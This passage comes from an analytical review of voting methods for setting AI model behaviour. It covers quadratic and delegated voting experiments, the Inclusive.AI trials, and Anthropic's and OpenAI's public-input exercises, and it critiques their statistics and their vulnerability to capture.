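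A developer might reasonably require two-thirds support before changing a clause. The Pirate Party's results suggest that a few large delegates could often decide such votes, because a high threshold may lie close to the usual level of support. If votes that delegates failed to cast also counted towards the total, they would favour the existing text, as they did on Cardano. This would suit a developer that didn't want to change anything. Counting only the votes cast would avoid the problem, as would the backup delegates that Li and Pournaras propose.

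The Uniswap case is relevant even to votes that don't use tokens. An AI company, or a business that depends on its models, could fund several apparently independent delegates and help them become well known. Each might hold too few votes to attract notice, but together they could decide the clauses that mattered to their sponsor. An organiser could require delegates to disclose who pays them, but would struggle to check the answers. Bongaerts and colleagues could identify the a16z affiliates because the firm had named them on its own website.

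## Experiments on whether people understand the methods

In a public vote on AI behaviour, most participants would be using a method they had never seen before. Studies of such methods often fail to separate whether people know the rule, whether they can use it to express what they want, and whether they like it. Someone may pass a quiz on quadratic voting and then spend her credits badly, and someone who misunderstands the method may still like it.

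People also fill in ballots they don't understand. The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot design for PR* (2026) describes tests of a ballot that told voters to approve as many candidates as they liked, but also said "elect 3". Participants often mistook the number of winners for the number of votes they had, and one worried that marking more than three candidates would disqualify her ballot. They relied on what they remembered from other elections and voted anyway. A quadratic ballot has more numbers that voters could confuse, since it shows a credit budget, a number of votes, the credits those votes use and the credits left.

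A good questionnaire measures understanding separately from ease of use and satisfaction. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023) concerns votes in which residents decide how to spend public money. Its questionnaire asked participants to pick the correct description of their voting method from four options. It also asked those who had distributed points which project they had given the most. Separate questions asked how easy the task was, how much they liked the interface and how well the method captured their preferences, so a participant could misidentify the method and still give top ratings on all three.

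### One ballot filled in two ways

Suppose a participant has 100 credits to divide among four clauses of a model specification. Compared with the clause on humour, she cares twice as much about each of the clauses on images and political topics, and four times as much about the one on medical advice. She thinks each credit gives her one vote, so she divides her credits in those proportions and expects 44 votes on medical advice.

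| Clause | How much she cares | Credits she sets aside | Whole votes they buy | Votes that match her concerns | Cost of those votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 4 | 44 | 6 | 8 | 64 |
| Images | 2 | 22 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Political topics | 2 | 22 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Humour | 1 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The software would refuse 44 votes, which cost 1,936 credits. But if she adds votes to each clause until the credits she set aside for it can't cover another, she ends up with 6, 4, 4 and 3 votes and 23 unspent credits. Medical advice then gets only twice as many votes as humour, although she cares about it four times as much. Her ballot breaks no rule, so the organiser can't tell that she made a mistake.

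The same mistake does not affect people with simpler concerns. Someone who cares equally about all four clauses correctly puts 25 credits on each and gets 5 votes on each. Someone who cares about only one is also right to put all 100 credits on it, which gives 10 votes. Only people who care about several clauses to different degrees lose votes on their main concern.

### Quadratic surveys and rating scales

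To test whether people can use the method, researchers need to learn what those people want from something other than the ballot. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021) used donations for this in *I can show what I really like*. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly gave each a quadratic survey or a Likert scale, on which people rate every item separately. One experiment asked which social causes deserved government money, and another asked people what mattered to them when watching a video. Participants then entered a lottery for $35 and said how much of the prize they would donate to each option if they won.

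*In a nutshell* (2022), a summary by the research group Crowd Dynamics Lab, reports that the quadratic answers matched the donations significantly better than the Likert answers did, but it does not give the size of the difference. Medium and large budgets worked better than small ones. This makes sense because a small budget allows few combinations of whole votes. With 10 credits, for example, nobody can cast more than 3 votes on any one issue.

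A third experiment changed one feature at a time. When each vote had a flat price, or when participants had no budget limit, the match was not significantly better than with a Likert scale. The researchers conclude that quadratic surveys need both the rising price and the budget limit. That conclusion goes further than these preliminary results allow, because failing to detect an improvement doesn't show that there was none. The results also don't compare quadratic and flat prices directly.

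These experiments are the best evidence that ordinary people can use quadratic voting to express their priorities. But a Likert scale is easy to outperform when options compete for money, because respondents can give every cause the top rating. A better match on average also doesn't rule out that a minority of participants misunderstood the method.

Other survey research supports this. Bassetti, Chen and Dias, in *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, cite work by Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten in which quadratic surveys identified the issues people cared about most better than Likert scales did, and reduced the noise from respondents who tend to give extreme answers. Chen co-wrote both the review and the studies it praises. Quarfoot and colleagues, who tested quadratic surveys in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, criticise ranking questions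 for burdening respondents without compelling evidence of more reliable answers. Quadratic surveys also take more work than rating scales, so they need the same kind of evidence.

More accurate survey answers may still not change decisions. Bassetti and colleagues ran a pilot in Brisbane, Australia, in which residents answered either a quadratic or a Likert survey on ten policy questions, and city councillors received a summary of either the quadratic or the Likert results. Councillors' support for a policy rose with residents' support for it, but the type of survey made little difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, each extra 0.1 of support among residents was associated with an extra 0.074 among councillors who received quadratic results and 0.071 among those who received Likert results.

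With about 26 councillors, the pilot could have detected only a large difference. Bassetti and colleagues say they expected more than 500 residents but don't give a final count. They also describe the random assignment inconsistently, as by person in one place and by suburb in another. They acknowledge that councillors may have followed their party leaders or distrusted the surveys.

They may also have misread the results. The sample explanation for councillors said that residents could cast several votes per question, up to a limit on their total votes, but not that each additional vote on a question cost more. A councillor relying on it would have assumed a flat price, as the participant with 44 credits for medical advice did, and would not have known that 8 votes cost a resident 64 credits while 2 votes cost only 4. The pilot did not test whether residents or councillors understood the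 method.

### The effort of a long ballot

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the mental effort of quadratic surveys in *Organize, Then Vote*. They recruited 41 people from an American college town and excluded one who thought the experiment was fake and hadn't taken it seriously. The other 40 divided credits among either 6 or 24 social causes, using either a plain list or a two-step interface in which they first sorted the causes as positive, neutral or negative. Each of the four groups had ten people.

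All 40 participants watched a video about the method and took a quiz. Anyone who got an answer wrong watched the video again or asked the researcher for help until they passed. Even after this, five participants (12.5%) were confused about how credits, votes and results fitted together, although they knew what each term meant. This is the clearest sign in these studies that knowing the rule and using it are different skills. The sample was small, but confusion could well be more common in a public online vote, where people wouldn't have a researcher to help them.

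| Survey | Median mental load (0–100) | Average time in minutes | People who settled for "good enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 causes, plain list | 39.0 | 2.3 | 6 of 10 |
| 6 causes, sorted first | 29.9 | 3.0 | 0 of 10 |
| 24 causes, plain list | 33.9 | 7.5 | 5 of 10 |
| 24 causes, sorted first | 42.7 | 12.0 | 3 of 10 |

Participants rated their own mental load, and none of the differences in the table's load column was statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues had expected the long list to feel harder, but on the plain interface its load ratings were, if anything, lower. They suspect that some participants took shortcuts. The last column is consistent with this, though it relies on one researcher's interpretation of the interviews.

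The effects on behaviour were clearer. People who sorted first spent 6 to 7 seconds longer on each cause, a difference of 0.49 standard deviations on the short survey and 0.41 on the long one. On the long survey, they also jumped around the list less, moving about nine fewer places for each cause. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper thought. The extra step could also explain the longer times, but 11 of 20 participants who sorted first said they felt good about their final answers, compared with 6 of 20 who did not sort first.

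The interface did not help people manage their budget. Some participants began by dividing their credits equally, and others gave every cause one, two or three votes and adjusted from there. A few started from four votes because the tutorial's example did. One participant thought she would have given medical research much more if she had seen it first. An organiser of a vote on AI behaviour might therefore be able to favour a clause by putting it first or using it in the tutorial. Randomising the order of clauses, as Cheng and colleagues did, would spread the effect of coming first evenly across the ballot.

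They recommend quadratic surveys for short lists of options or for decisions important enough to justify the time. Real votes have been far longer, such as Taiwan's 2019 Presidential Hackathon, which put 136 proposals on one quadratic ballot. A ballot with 25 clauses of a model specification would be about as long as the survey with 24 causes, which took people 8 to 12 minutes on a large screen in a quiet laboratory. But they were dividing credits among familiar causes, such as medical research, while clauses about AI behaviour would need careful reading first. The argument for equal credits works best when people vote on many minor questions, but long ballots tempt people to take shortcuts.

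### People can like a method they don't understand

Most evidence that people like such ballots comes from cumulative voting, in which voters distribute a fixed number of points and every point counts the same. For *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, Wellings, Banaie Heravan and colleagues (2023) invited 90 Swiss students to compare it with ranking, and 27 took part. Three-quarters preferred cumulative voting and 19% preferred ranking. But when asked about methods in general, the students leaned towards simple ones over more accurate but complex ones.

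The students also rated how well each method let them express their preferences. Cumulative voting scored 7.6 out of 10 and ranking 6.1. The paper wrongly reports this difference as significant, but the p-value was 0.15, so it could easily be due to chance. Wellings and colleagues expect their findings to apply to quadratic voting if organisers add some explanation. However, every vote in cumulative voting uses the same number of credits, whereas in quadratic voting each extra vote for an option uses more credits than the last, and this is the part people are most likely to misunderstand.

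The Swiss city of Aarau used cumulative voting in a real vote in 2023, when 1,703 people each distributed 10 points among at least three local projects. Pournaras (2025), an advocate of such methods who also co-wrote the student study, reports in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that voters preferred the new system and found it fairer, even if their own projects lost. But the city also introduced a new way of counting votes, meant to give more people at least one winning project. People may have liked the results of that change more than the ballot, so their approval is poor evidence that they understood the method. The same is true of satisfaction scores from votes on AI behaviour.

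### People delegate too often

Delegated voting looks easier because a voter only has to name someone, but judging when delegating helps the group is harder. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that tested this.

In the laboratory experiment, 300 people, mostly students, tried to guess in groups which of two boxes held a prize. Each person received a private hint and knew how reliable it was. Experts' hints were right 70% of the time, and non-experts' hints were right between 50% and 70% of the time. Groups had either five members, including one expert, or 15 members, including three experts. In some rounds, non-experts could vote or hand their vote to a randomly chosen expert. In others, they could vote or abstain.

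Mooers and colleagues calculated how often people should use these options if everyone wanted the group to be right.

| Group size | Ideal share who delegate | Accuracy if all vote | Accuracy with ideal delegation | Accuracy with ideal abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% | 72.4% |
| 15 | 16.2% | 83.2% | 84.3% | 84.9% |

In a group of five, people should delegate only if their own hint is right less than 54.3% of the time. Someone whose hint is right 60% of the time should vote, even though the expert knows more, because their own hint gives the group a separate piece of information.

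Participants delegated between two and three and a half times as often as they should have. When they could abstain instead, they did so about as often as the ideal of 40%. They understood the basic rule, since they delegated less when their hints were more reliable. But even people whose hints were right at least 65% of the time delegated 37% of the time in small groups and 27% in larger ones. With hints that good, they abstained only 9% of the time in small groups and 13% in larger ones.

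Delegation produced fewer correct decisions than voting by everyone in three of four comparisons, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The methods usually led to the same decision, which left few cases to compare. Mooers and colleagues therefore resampled their data to simulate 100,000 repetitions of the experiment and counted only the decisions on which two methods disagreed. Voting by everyone did better than delegation in 70% of the repetitions for groups of five and 67% for groups of 15. It did better than abstention in only 44% and 31%, respectively. The margin was usually small. In the most common result for groups of five, delegation was right in 46% of the disputed decisions and voting by everyone in 54%.

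Exact percentages might have encouraged people to delegate, because they made it obvious that the expert's hint was better. The other experiment removed the percentages. In it, 550 people recruited online watched 300 moving dots for one second. Either 3% or 5% of the dots moved together to the left or right, and participants had to say which way. They could then vote or, depending on their group, delegate or abstain. The fifth of participants who had been most accurate in recent rounds served as experts.

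Participants again delegated far more often than they abstained, more than twice as often in groups of five. Having everyone vote was the most accurate method overall. In the simulated repetitions, it did better than delegation in 87% of cases for groups of five, 97% for groups of 15 and 95% for groups of 125. It did better than abstention in only 58%, 69% and 48% of cases, respectively. There was only one real group of 125 for each method.

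On the easier version of the task, participants judged their own accuracy well, estimating 58% when the true average was 59%. But they thought experts were right 71% of the time, when the true figure was 63%. A public that overrates experts would be too willing to delegate to anyone with credentials, including company-sponsored delegates.

Mooers and colleagues suspect that people compare themselves only with the expert and forget that others are delegating too, whereas abstaining may prompt them to think about who will still vote. This explanation is plausible but unproven. In the laboratory, participants learned after each round how many others had delegated, but this had little effect on what they did next.

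The field tests by Berinsky and colleagues were more favourable to delegation, since people who knew one another tended to delegate their votes to the better informed. Mooers and colleagues point out that these tests produced little data and that delegation did not lead to significantly more correct answers than having everyone vote. The two sets of experiments are compatible, since people may be good at choosing delegates among acquaintances and still delegate too often. Participants in a vote on AI behaviour would mostly choose among strangers, which neither set of experiments tested. Both also used questions with correct answers, so they don't show whether people can find a delegate who shares their values.

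### Whom the mistakes would help

Misunderstanding helps an attacker only if it affects one side more than the other. Suppose 520 people support a clause on medical advice and 480 oppose it, and each should cast 8 votes. If they all do, supporters win by 4,160 votes to 3,840. If a third of the people on each side cast 6 votes by mistake, supporters still win, by about 3,810 to 3,520. If a third of supporters make the mistake and no opponents do, supporters lose by about 3,810 to 3,840.

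Education could create such an imbalance if people with more schooling made fewer mistakes and also held different views. This is plausible, but no known experiment compares quadratic voting errors by education, or coached voters with uncoached ones. The usual design makes such differences hard to detect. Cheng and colleagues helped everyone until they passed the quiz. Liang's (2020) plan for *Quadratic Voting with Asymmetric Information about Policy Effects* went further and required people to show that they had mastered the game before joining the main experiment. This is sensible for testing the theory, but it excludes the people whose mistakes matter most in a public vote.

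The case that misunderstanding favours organised groups is stronger, because it follows partly from the arithmetic. A trade association can tell its members to put all their credits on the medical clause. Each member then casts 10 votes there, whether or not she understands how credits convert into votes. Suppose the association faces 1,000 people with the concerns in the worked ballot. If those people vote correctly and cast 8 votes each, the association needs 800 members. If they all treat credits as votes and cast only 6 each, it needs 600. Confusion among the general public would therefore reduce the number of members needed for capture by a quarter, even if the association's own members were just as confused.

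Better software could remove that discount by calculating votes from how much participants say they care about each clause. The woman with four concerns would then get her 8, 4, 4 and 2 votes without doing any arithmetic. The association would still need 800 members, because concentrating credits on one clause is a legitimate use of the method.

A trial could also measure the imbalance directly. The organiser would ask participants about their priorities before explaining the method, coach a randomly chosen half of them, and record everyone's education. Comparing the ballots with the stated priorities would show who made mistakes and which clauses lost votes as a result.

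## Randomised trials of quadratic voting on AI model behaviour

Sharma and colleagues have run two randomised trials in which people used quadratic voting to decide how an AI model should behave. Both took place on Inclusive.AI, a website the researchers built with support from an OpenAI grant. The first was the nurse-and-CEO trial. In the second, participants voted on how a model should summarise a video of a political debate.

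Each trial compared quadratic voting, in which tokens served as credits, with a weighted vote, in which every token counted as one vote. Sharma and colleagues often call the weighted vote "ranked voting", but their description is closer to the cumulative voting used in Aarau.

The trials also varied how the tokens were distributed. In some groups everyone had the same number, while in others a fifth of the participants held 80% of them, to imitate DAOs whose early adopters have most of the power. Suppose 25 people share 2,500 tokens in this second way, so that five have 400 each and the other 20 have 25 each. In a weighted vote, the five cast 2,000 votes and the rest cast 500. In a quadratic vote where everyone backs a single option, the five cast 20 votes each and the rest cast 5 each. Each group then has 100 votes in total, so the five's share falls from 80% to 50%.

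### From a conversation to a ballot

The first trial had 177 participants: 102 from countries in the Global South, such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and 75 blind people in the United States. Sharma and colleagues chose these groups because companies rarely consult them about AI models that may harm them. They recruited participants through their own contacts, Facebook and direct messages, accepted only people who already used generative AI, and paid each $40 for about an hour.

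Participants first saw an OpenAI DALL·E image of a nurse helping a CEO. The website asked whether they would want it presented differently, and a chatbot followed up on their answer to help them work out what they wanted. They then discussed the issue online with other participants. If a group couldn't think of a topic, the website suggested some from a pilot with 56 people. Finally, everyone voted and filled in a survey.

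People expressed scattered views to the chatbot but disagreed more openly with one another. Sharma and colleagues connect this to chatbots' tendency to agree with users. Participants in both groups often accepted a stereotype if it matched the workforce, but wanted the model to produce several images to choose from.

None of the four options on the ballot offered several images, and only the organisers, acting as the developer, could put a proposal to the vote.

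### What the voting method changed

The table combines the equal and unequal groups and shows how the average participant divided her tokens among the four options.

| Option | Global South, quadratic | Global South, weighted | Blind users, quadratic | Blind users, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model | 12.8% | 13.1% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| Use additional user information | 15.5% | 26.7% | 21.0% | 22.8% |
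| Track and apply preferences | 32.9% | 31.1% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Add flags and tags | 26.1% | 22.2% | 33.8% | 31.5% |
| Not allocated | 12.8% | 7.0% | 3.6% | 0.5% |

In the Global South group, the voting method made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). Participants gave much less support to the option of using additional information about the user under quadratic voting. Other options gained only about half of what it lost, and the rest matches an increase in tokens that went to no option. Sharma and colleagues don't explain this increase, but some participants may have left tokens unspent or not finished their ballots. Tracking preferences came first under both methods.

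Among blind participants, support for using additional information was only about 2 percentage points lower under quadratic voting, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.37). The researchers tested two factors in two groups, making four tests in total. If neither factor had any effect, at least one of four independent tests would still give a p-value of about 0.02 or lower about 9% of the time.

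The result for the Global South also weakened to p = 0.11 when the researchers allowed the effect of the method to depend on how they had distributed the tokens. Sharma, Kwon and colleagues acknowledge in *Inclusive.AI*, an earlier account of the trial, that nothing was significant in this analysis, and they suspect that a larger sample might have shown an effect. With the coding they describe, this analysis tests the method only among people in the unequal groups, about half of the sample. The weaker result is therefore not evidence against the effect, because it comes from a less sensitive test of it.

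Distributing tokens unequally had no significant main effect on how people divided them (p = 0.63 in the Global South and 0.40 among blind users). In the second analysis, Sharma and colleagues call a result of p = 0.08 among blind users significant, although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. If the same reasoning about coding applies, this result comes from two groups of 18 people who used the weighted vote. Adding flags led in the equal group with 41%, and tracking preferences led in the unequal group with 38%.

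These averages can't show whether the people with the most tokens captured the vote, because each person's division of tokens counts equally in them, whether she held 25 or 400. To detect capture, the researchers would have to compare the real result with a recount in which everyone had equal power.

Token shares are also a poor way to compare the two methods. Someone who wants to give one option twice as many votes as another would split her tokens 67 to 33 in a weighted vote, but 80 to 20 in a quadratic one. People with the same preferences would therefore produce different token shares under the two methods, even if they understood both perfectly. Comparing the votes those tokens produced would be more informative.

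### How democratic the vote felt

Participants enjoyed the first trial, rating it 6.23 out of 7 on average. The survey also asked about the fairness of the vote and ten aspects of democracy adapted from V-Dem, a project that measures democracy across countries. The table shows how ratings under quadratic voting differed from those under weighted voting, in points on the rating scale.

| Measure | Difference under quadratic voting | p-value |
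|---|---|---|
| Fairness | +0.39 | 0.037 |
| Political equality | +0.26 | 0.058 |
| Civil liberties | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Participatory democracy | −0.22 | 0.044 |
| Liberal democracy | −0.21 | 0.059 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | −0.21 | 0.081 |
| Good at maintaining order | −0.33 | 0.031 |

People found quadratic voting fairer but rated it lower on several other measures. Sharma and colleagues describe the last result as favourable to quadratic voting, but its negative sign implies the opposite unless they reversed the scale.

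Equal power had clearer effects. People with equal tokens worried much less (by 0.97 points) that the distribution of power would lead to an unexpected outcome, and they rated the process 0.28 points higher on electoral democracy (p = 0.001). There was also some support for combining equal power with quadratic voting, because quadratic voting's advantage in ratings of how meaningful the method was for including people's voices was 0.62 points larger when tokens were equal (p = 0.003).

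The survey produced 23 measures, so about one comparison between the methods should look significant by chance even if people felt the same about both. A strict correction for 23 tests would require a p-value of about 0.002 or less. None of the results in the table meets that standard, though the result for the combination comes close. The two results for equal power do meet it.

### Summarising a political debate

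Sharma, Potter and colleagues, in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, report the second trial, which used a six-minute clip from a 2020 US presidential debate. The researchers first interviewed ten journalists and media specialists, who helped them choose the video and critiqued ChatGPT's summary of it. The experts found the summary accurate but thought it missed the debate's tone and conflict.

The 114 voters were US residents recruited through CloudResearch, a company that supplies survey participants, and received $30 each. They read the model's summary, told a chatbot whether they found it useful, discussed it in groups and had 48 hours to vote. A pilot with 20 people had shaped the four options. Plainer options about facts and emotions replaced two of the original ones, "Context-Aware Adaptation" and "Advanced Modality Integration Technique".

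| Voting method and token split | People | More specific facts | Speakers' emotions | User feedback loop | Keep current model | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 29 | 43.0% | 26.0% | 15.2% | 8.1% | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, unequal | 30 | 32.7% | 30.8% | 21.9% | 11.9% | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal | 27 | 39.4% | 29.3% | 19.0% | 11.9% | 3.96 |
| Weighted, unequal | 28 | 40.4% | 24.2% | 18.8% | 14.0% | 3.93 |

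The option "Provide more specific facts" led in all four groups, yet the abstract states that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes". The researchers report no significance test of how people divided their tokens, and the figures give little reason to expect a large effect. Averaged over both token splits, the facts option received about 38% under quadratic voting and 40% under weighted voting. The margin of error on that difference is roughly 10 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

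Sharma and colleagues also suggest that participants with 80% of the power influenced the results, because the gap between the emotions option and the feedback option was narrower in the unequal groups. But these averages, too, count everyone equally, so the extra weight of those participants' votes can't explain the narrower gap. It could be due to chance, or to people dividing their tokens differently when power was unequal.

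The winning option, "Provide more specific facts", also doesn't settle whether the model should correct a candidate who makes a false claim. In the discussions, some participants called fact-checking crucial, others didn't want it, and one pointed out that fact-checkers can be biased. OpenAI could follow the vote and still decide this more contentious part of the policy itself.

Quadratic voting with equal power received the lowest rating in the last column. The published paper presents these ratings as satisfaction with the process. An earlier version, *From Experts to the Public* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), describes the same four numbers as ratings of how well the process maintained order. The four ratings differ only slightly, whichever they measure.

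Other answers were more favourable. Participants were less worried about unexpected outcomes under quadratic voting (by 0.48 points, p = 0.013) and with equal power (by 0.40 points, p = 0.038). Quadratic voting reduced this worry by 1.15 points more when power was equal (p = 0.002). These figures imply a reduction of about one point among people with equal power and almost none among the others.

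Equal power also raised perceived political equality by 0.81 points (p < 0.001). In the 2024 version, quadratic voting also raised scores, by 0.49 points on political equality (p = 0.037) and 0.25 on liberal democracy (p = 0.036). The gain on liberal democracy conflicts with the first trial, where quadratic voting scored 0.21 points lower on that measure.

The wording of the questions may explain some of this inconsistency. Sharma and colleagues measured political equality by asking whether wealthy people have more political influence than ordinary citizens, and whether all ethnic and religious groups have equal rights. Participants could have taken these questions to be about the vote they had just taken part in or about the United States. One statement about liberal democracy concerned whether AI models would operate without interference from their developers, which has little to do with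 the method of counting votes.

### The case for quadratic voting with equal power

Sharma and colleagues conclude that quadratic voting with equal power is a promising way to make democratic decisions about contested AI behaviour. Their trials support equal power more strongly than quadratic voting. People consistently preferred equal tokens, but a developer could also give everyone equal tokens under a weighted vote, or give everyone one vote.

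Both papers claim that quadratic voting gave marginalised people significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. No group in either trial used one person, one vote, so the trials can't support that comparison. In the first trial, every participant belonged to a group the researchers considered underserved, so there was no better-served majority for them to outvote. The second trial didn't recruit people for being marginalised.

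The trials also could not test whether people save their tokens for the questions they care about most, because each ballot contained only one question. A blind participant who depends on image models every day and one who hardly cares about them had equally good reason to spend all their tokens on that question. A trial with ten unrelated questions and one shared budget could test this.

The participants also differed from the general public in ways that could affect their opinion of the method. In the first trial, 73% had at least a bachelor's degree and 52% used AI tools almost every day. These figures are slightly uncertain, because Sharma and colleagues gave the same percentages and satisfaction averages in their earlier report for 183 participants instead of 177. In the second trial, 51% of participants identified as Democrats and 22% as Republicans. People who volunteer for an hour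 of paid discussion about AI may also enjoy complicated ballots more than most voters would.

### Understanding, fake accounts and delegates

Neither trial reports a test of whether participants understood quadratic voting. Participants in the first could ask an AI agent to explain their voting method, and those in the second watched a two-minute introduction to the website and its tasks. Participants' comments suggest that their understanding varied. One participant in the second trial correctly explained that the square root of a person's tokens determined their power. A participant in the first trial praised quadratic voting because it "allows the minority to receive points which increase the overall transparency", which is hard to connect to the rule. Some Republicans and independents in the second trial worried about the method's complexity.

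The researchers also didn't test an attack using fake accounts. Participants logged in with an email address, which would be weak protection in an open vote because one person can have many addresses. Sharma and colleagues warn that bots and people with multiple accounts could sway the outcome, and suggest biometric or identity checks for later versions. Participants couldn't delegate their votes either, so the trials provide no evidence about liquid democracy. Some participants had extra tokens, which gave them more power, as super-voters have, but the researchers had assigned it, so other participants hadn't chosen them and couldn't take their votes back.

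Neither paper reports that OpenAI changed a model in response to the votes. Participants in the first trial gave an average of 6.14 out of 7 when asked whether the process would use their contributions appropriately, but some doubted it. One blind participant feared that developers would put commercial needs first or find it too much work to accommodate disabled people. After hearing similar doubts in the second trial, Sharma and colleagues called for government guidelines and audits to check that developers act on the results. They also proposed a "Challenge this Response" button in ChatGPT, which would let users dispute an answer, discuss it with others and vote on changes to the model.

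## How AI developers have collected public input

Inclusive.AI was a research prototype. Developers collecting public input on their own models have recruited panels instead of opening a vote to everyone. Recruiting a panel makes it harder to take part with fake accounts, and nobody in these exercises could hold another person's vote. However, the organiser made most of the decisions that shaped the result.

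The table compares three such exercises. Anthropic ran the earliest with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes that exercise. OpenAI ran the second, called collective alignment, in 2025. The third, Global Dialogues, is a continuing series run by the Collective Intelligence Project.

| Question | Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | Collective alignment (2025) | Global Dialogues, round 9 |
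|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | 1,002 US adults who knew of generative AI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | 1,103 people in 69 countries |
| Who wrote the options? | Mostly participants | OpenAI | The organisers, with expert advice |
| How did the organiser combine the answers? | By agreement across opinion groups | By comparing people's rankings with an AI model's | Mainly as percentages |
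| What changed? | An experimental model | Parts of OpenAI's model specification | No model change reported |
| Who could overrule the result? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Any developer that received it |

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its models partly on a list of written principles. The model produces pairs of answers to a prompt, an AI system picks the one that fits a principle better, and training makes such answers more likely. The 2023 experiment replaced the company's principles with the public's.

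A survey company recruited the panel to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match it by race. The organisers excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, the organisers required participants to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. People in pilots without examples were often confused about what to write, so the organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's own principles.

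Moderators then removed duplicate, offensive and unintelligible statements, and any they considered irrelevant. The organisers chose the new principles from the remaining 275.

### How Polis rewards agreement across groups

Polis compares people's votes and sorts those who vote alike into groups. In this experiment it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. The organisers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other:

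score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300, and they vote on two statements about the nurse and the CEO.

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the workforce | 95% | 30% | 75.5% | 0.29 |
| Offer several images | 74% | 74% | 74% | 0.55 |

More people agree with the first statement, but the second gets a much higher score because both groups support it.

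Under quadratic voting, the result for the first statement would depend on how strongly people felt about it. Suppose its 755 supporters cast 2 votes each. If the other 245 people oppose it strongly and cast 8 votes each, it loses by 1,960 votes to 1,510. If they oppose it mildly and also cast 2 votes each, it wins by 1,510 to 490. The Polis score is low in both cases because it doesn't measure how much people care. Under liquid democracy, the result would depend on whom people trusted to vote for them. If most of group B had delegated to members of group A, the statement could pass with little recorded opposition.

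The score protects only minorities that form a group of their own. If blind users made up 5% of each group and all rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score 0.90. Under quadratic voting, blind users could put all their credits into opposing it. If they each cast 10 votes and everyone else cast 2, they would have about a fifth of the votes instead of a twentieth. They would still lose, but the organiser would see how strongly they objected.

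*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly fair. The organisers accepted statements that scored about 0.723 or higher, so at least 72% of each group had to agree, or about 85% if both groups agreed at the same rate. A majority of the panel could not impose a statement that the smaller group disliked, but it could impose one on a minority scattered across both groups.

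In an open exercise, an attacker's fake accounts could also veto a statement if they voted alike and Polis treated them as a third group. Polis scores a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it, so if none of the fake accounts agreed, the score would be zero. Under quadratic voting, the fake accounts would have to outvote the statement's supporters to block it.

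Chance probably also affected which statements were included. If participants had spread their votes evenly over the 275 remaining statements, each would have received about 139 votes, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. For a statement with 85% support in both groups, chance would then typically move the score by about 0.05. The median score was 0.70, so many statements may have been close enough to the cut-off for a shift of that size to change whether they were included.

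### What the public's principles changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they followed the public's list of principles or Anthropic's. About half of the ideas appeared in both lists. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities.

The two models performed about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. Human raters found Anthropic's model slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, which means they would prefer it in about 53% of direct comparisons. The public's model matched Americans' political opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less closely across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this was because it more often declined to give opinions, which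 fits the public's request for impartiality.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, takes the lower bias as evidence that public input can improve a model. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she urges Anthropic to open its next constitution to the public. The experiment shows that ordinary people's principles can produce a model that works well, but it doesn't establish that public involvement itself reduced the bias. Employees who wrote equally strong principles about impartiality and accessibility might have achieved the same result.

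The tests also did not directly measure whether the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated this for such models. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. A participant whose statement was included in the list therefore could not be sure that it would affect a particular answer.

### From OpenAI's grants to its model specification

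OpenAI took a less direct approach in 2023, giving grants of $100,000 each to ten teams. Its employees and outside experts chose them from nearly 1,000 applicants. The teams experimented with different participants, questions and ways of combining answers. One team worked on Inclusive.AI, and three others looked for agreement across groups, as Polis does. In one project with US participants, every resulting guideline, including those on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

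In its review of the programme, OpenAI reports two problems that would also affect a quadratic or delegated vote. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how models behaved. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, so a single vote might record views that people soon abandon. The review contains no mention of a model being changed as a result of the grants, but OpenAI announced a new team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks OpenAI did far less afterwards than a company with its reach could have done.

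OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project led to changes in its model specification. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four AI-generated answers to each and explaining the ranking, but did not read the specification. OpenAI chose prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best response. It produced three of the answers to each prompt to represent different opinions, and its GPT-4o model supplied the fourth.

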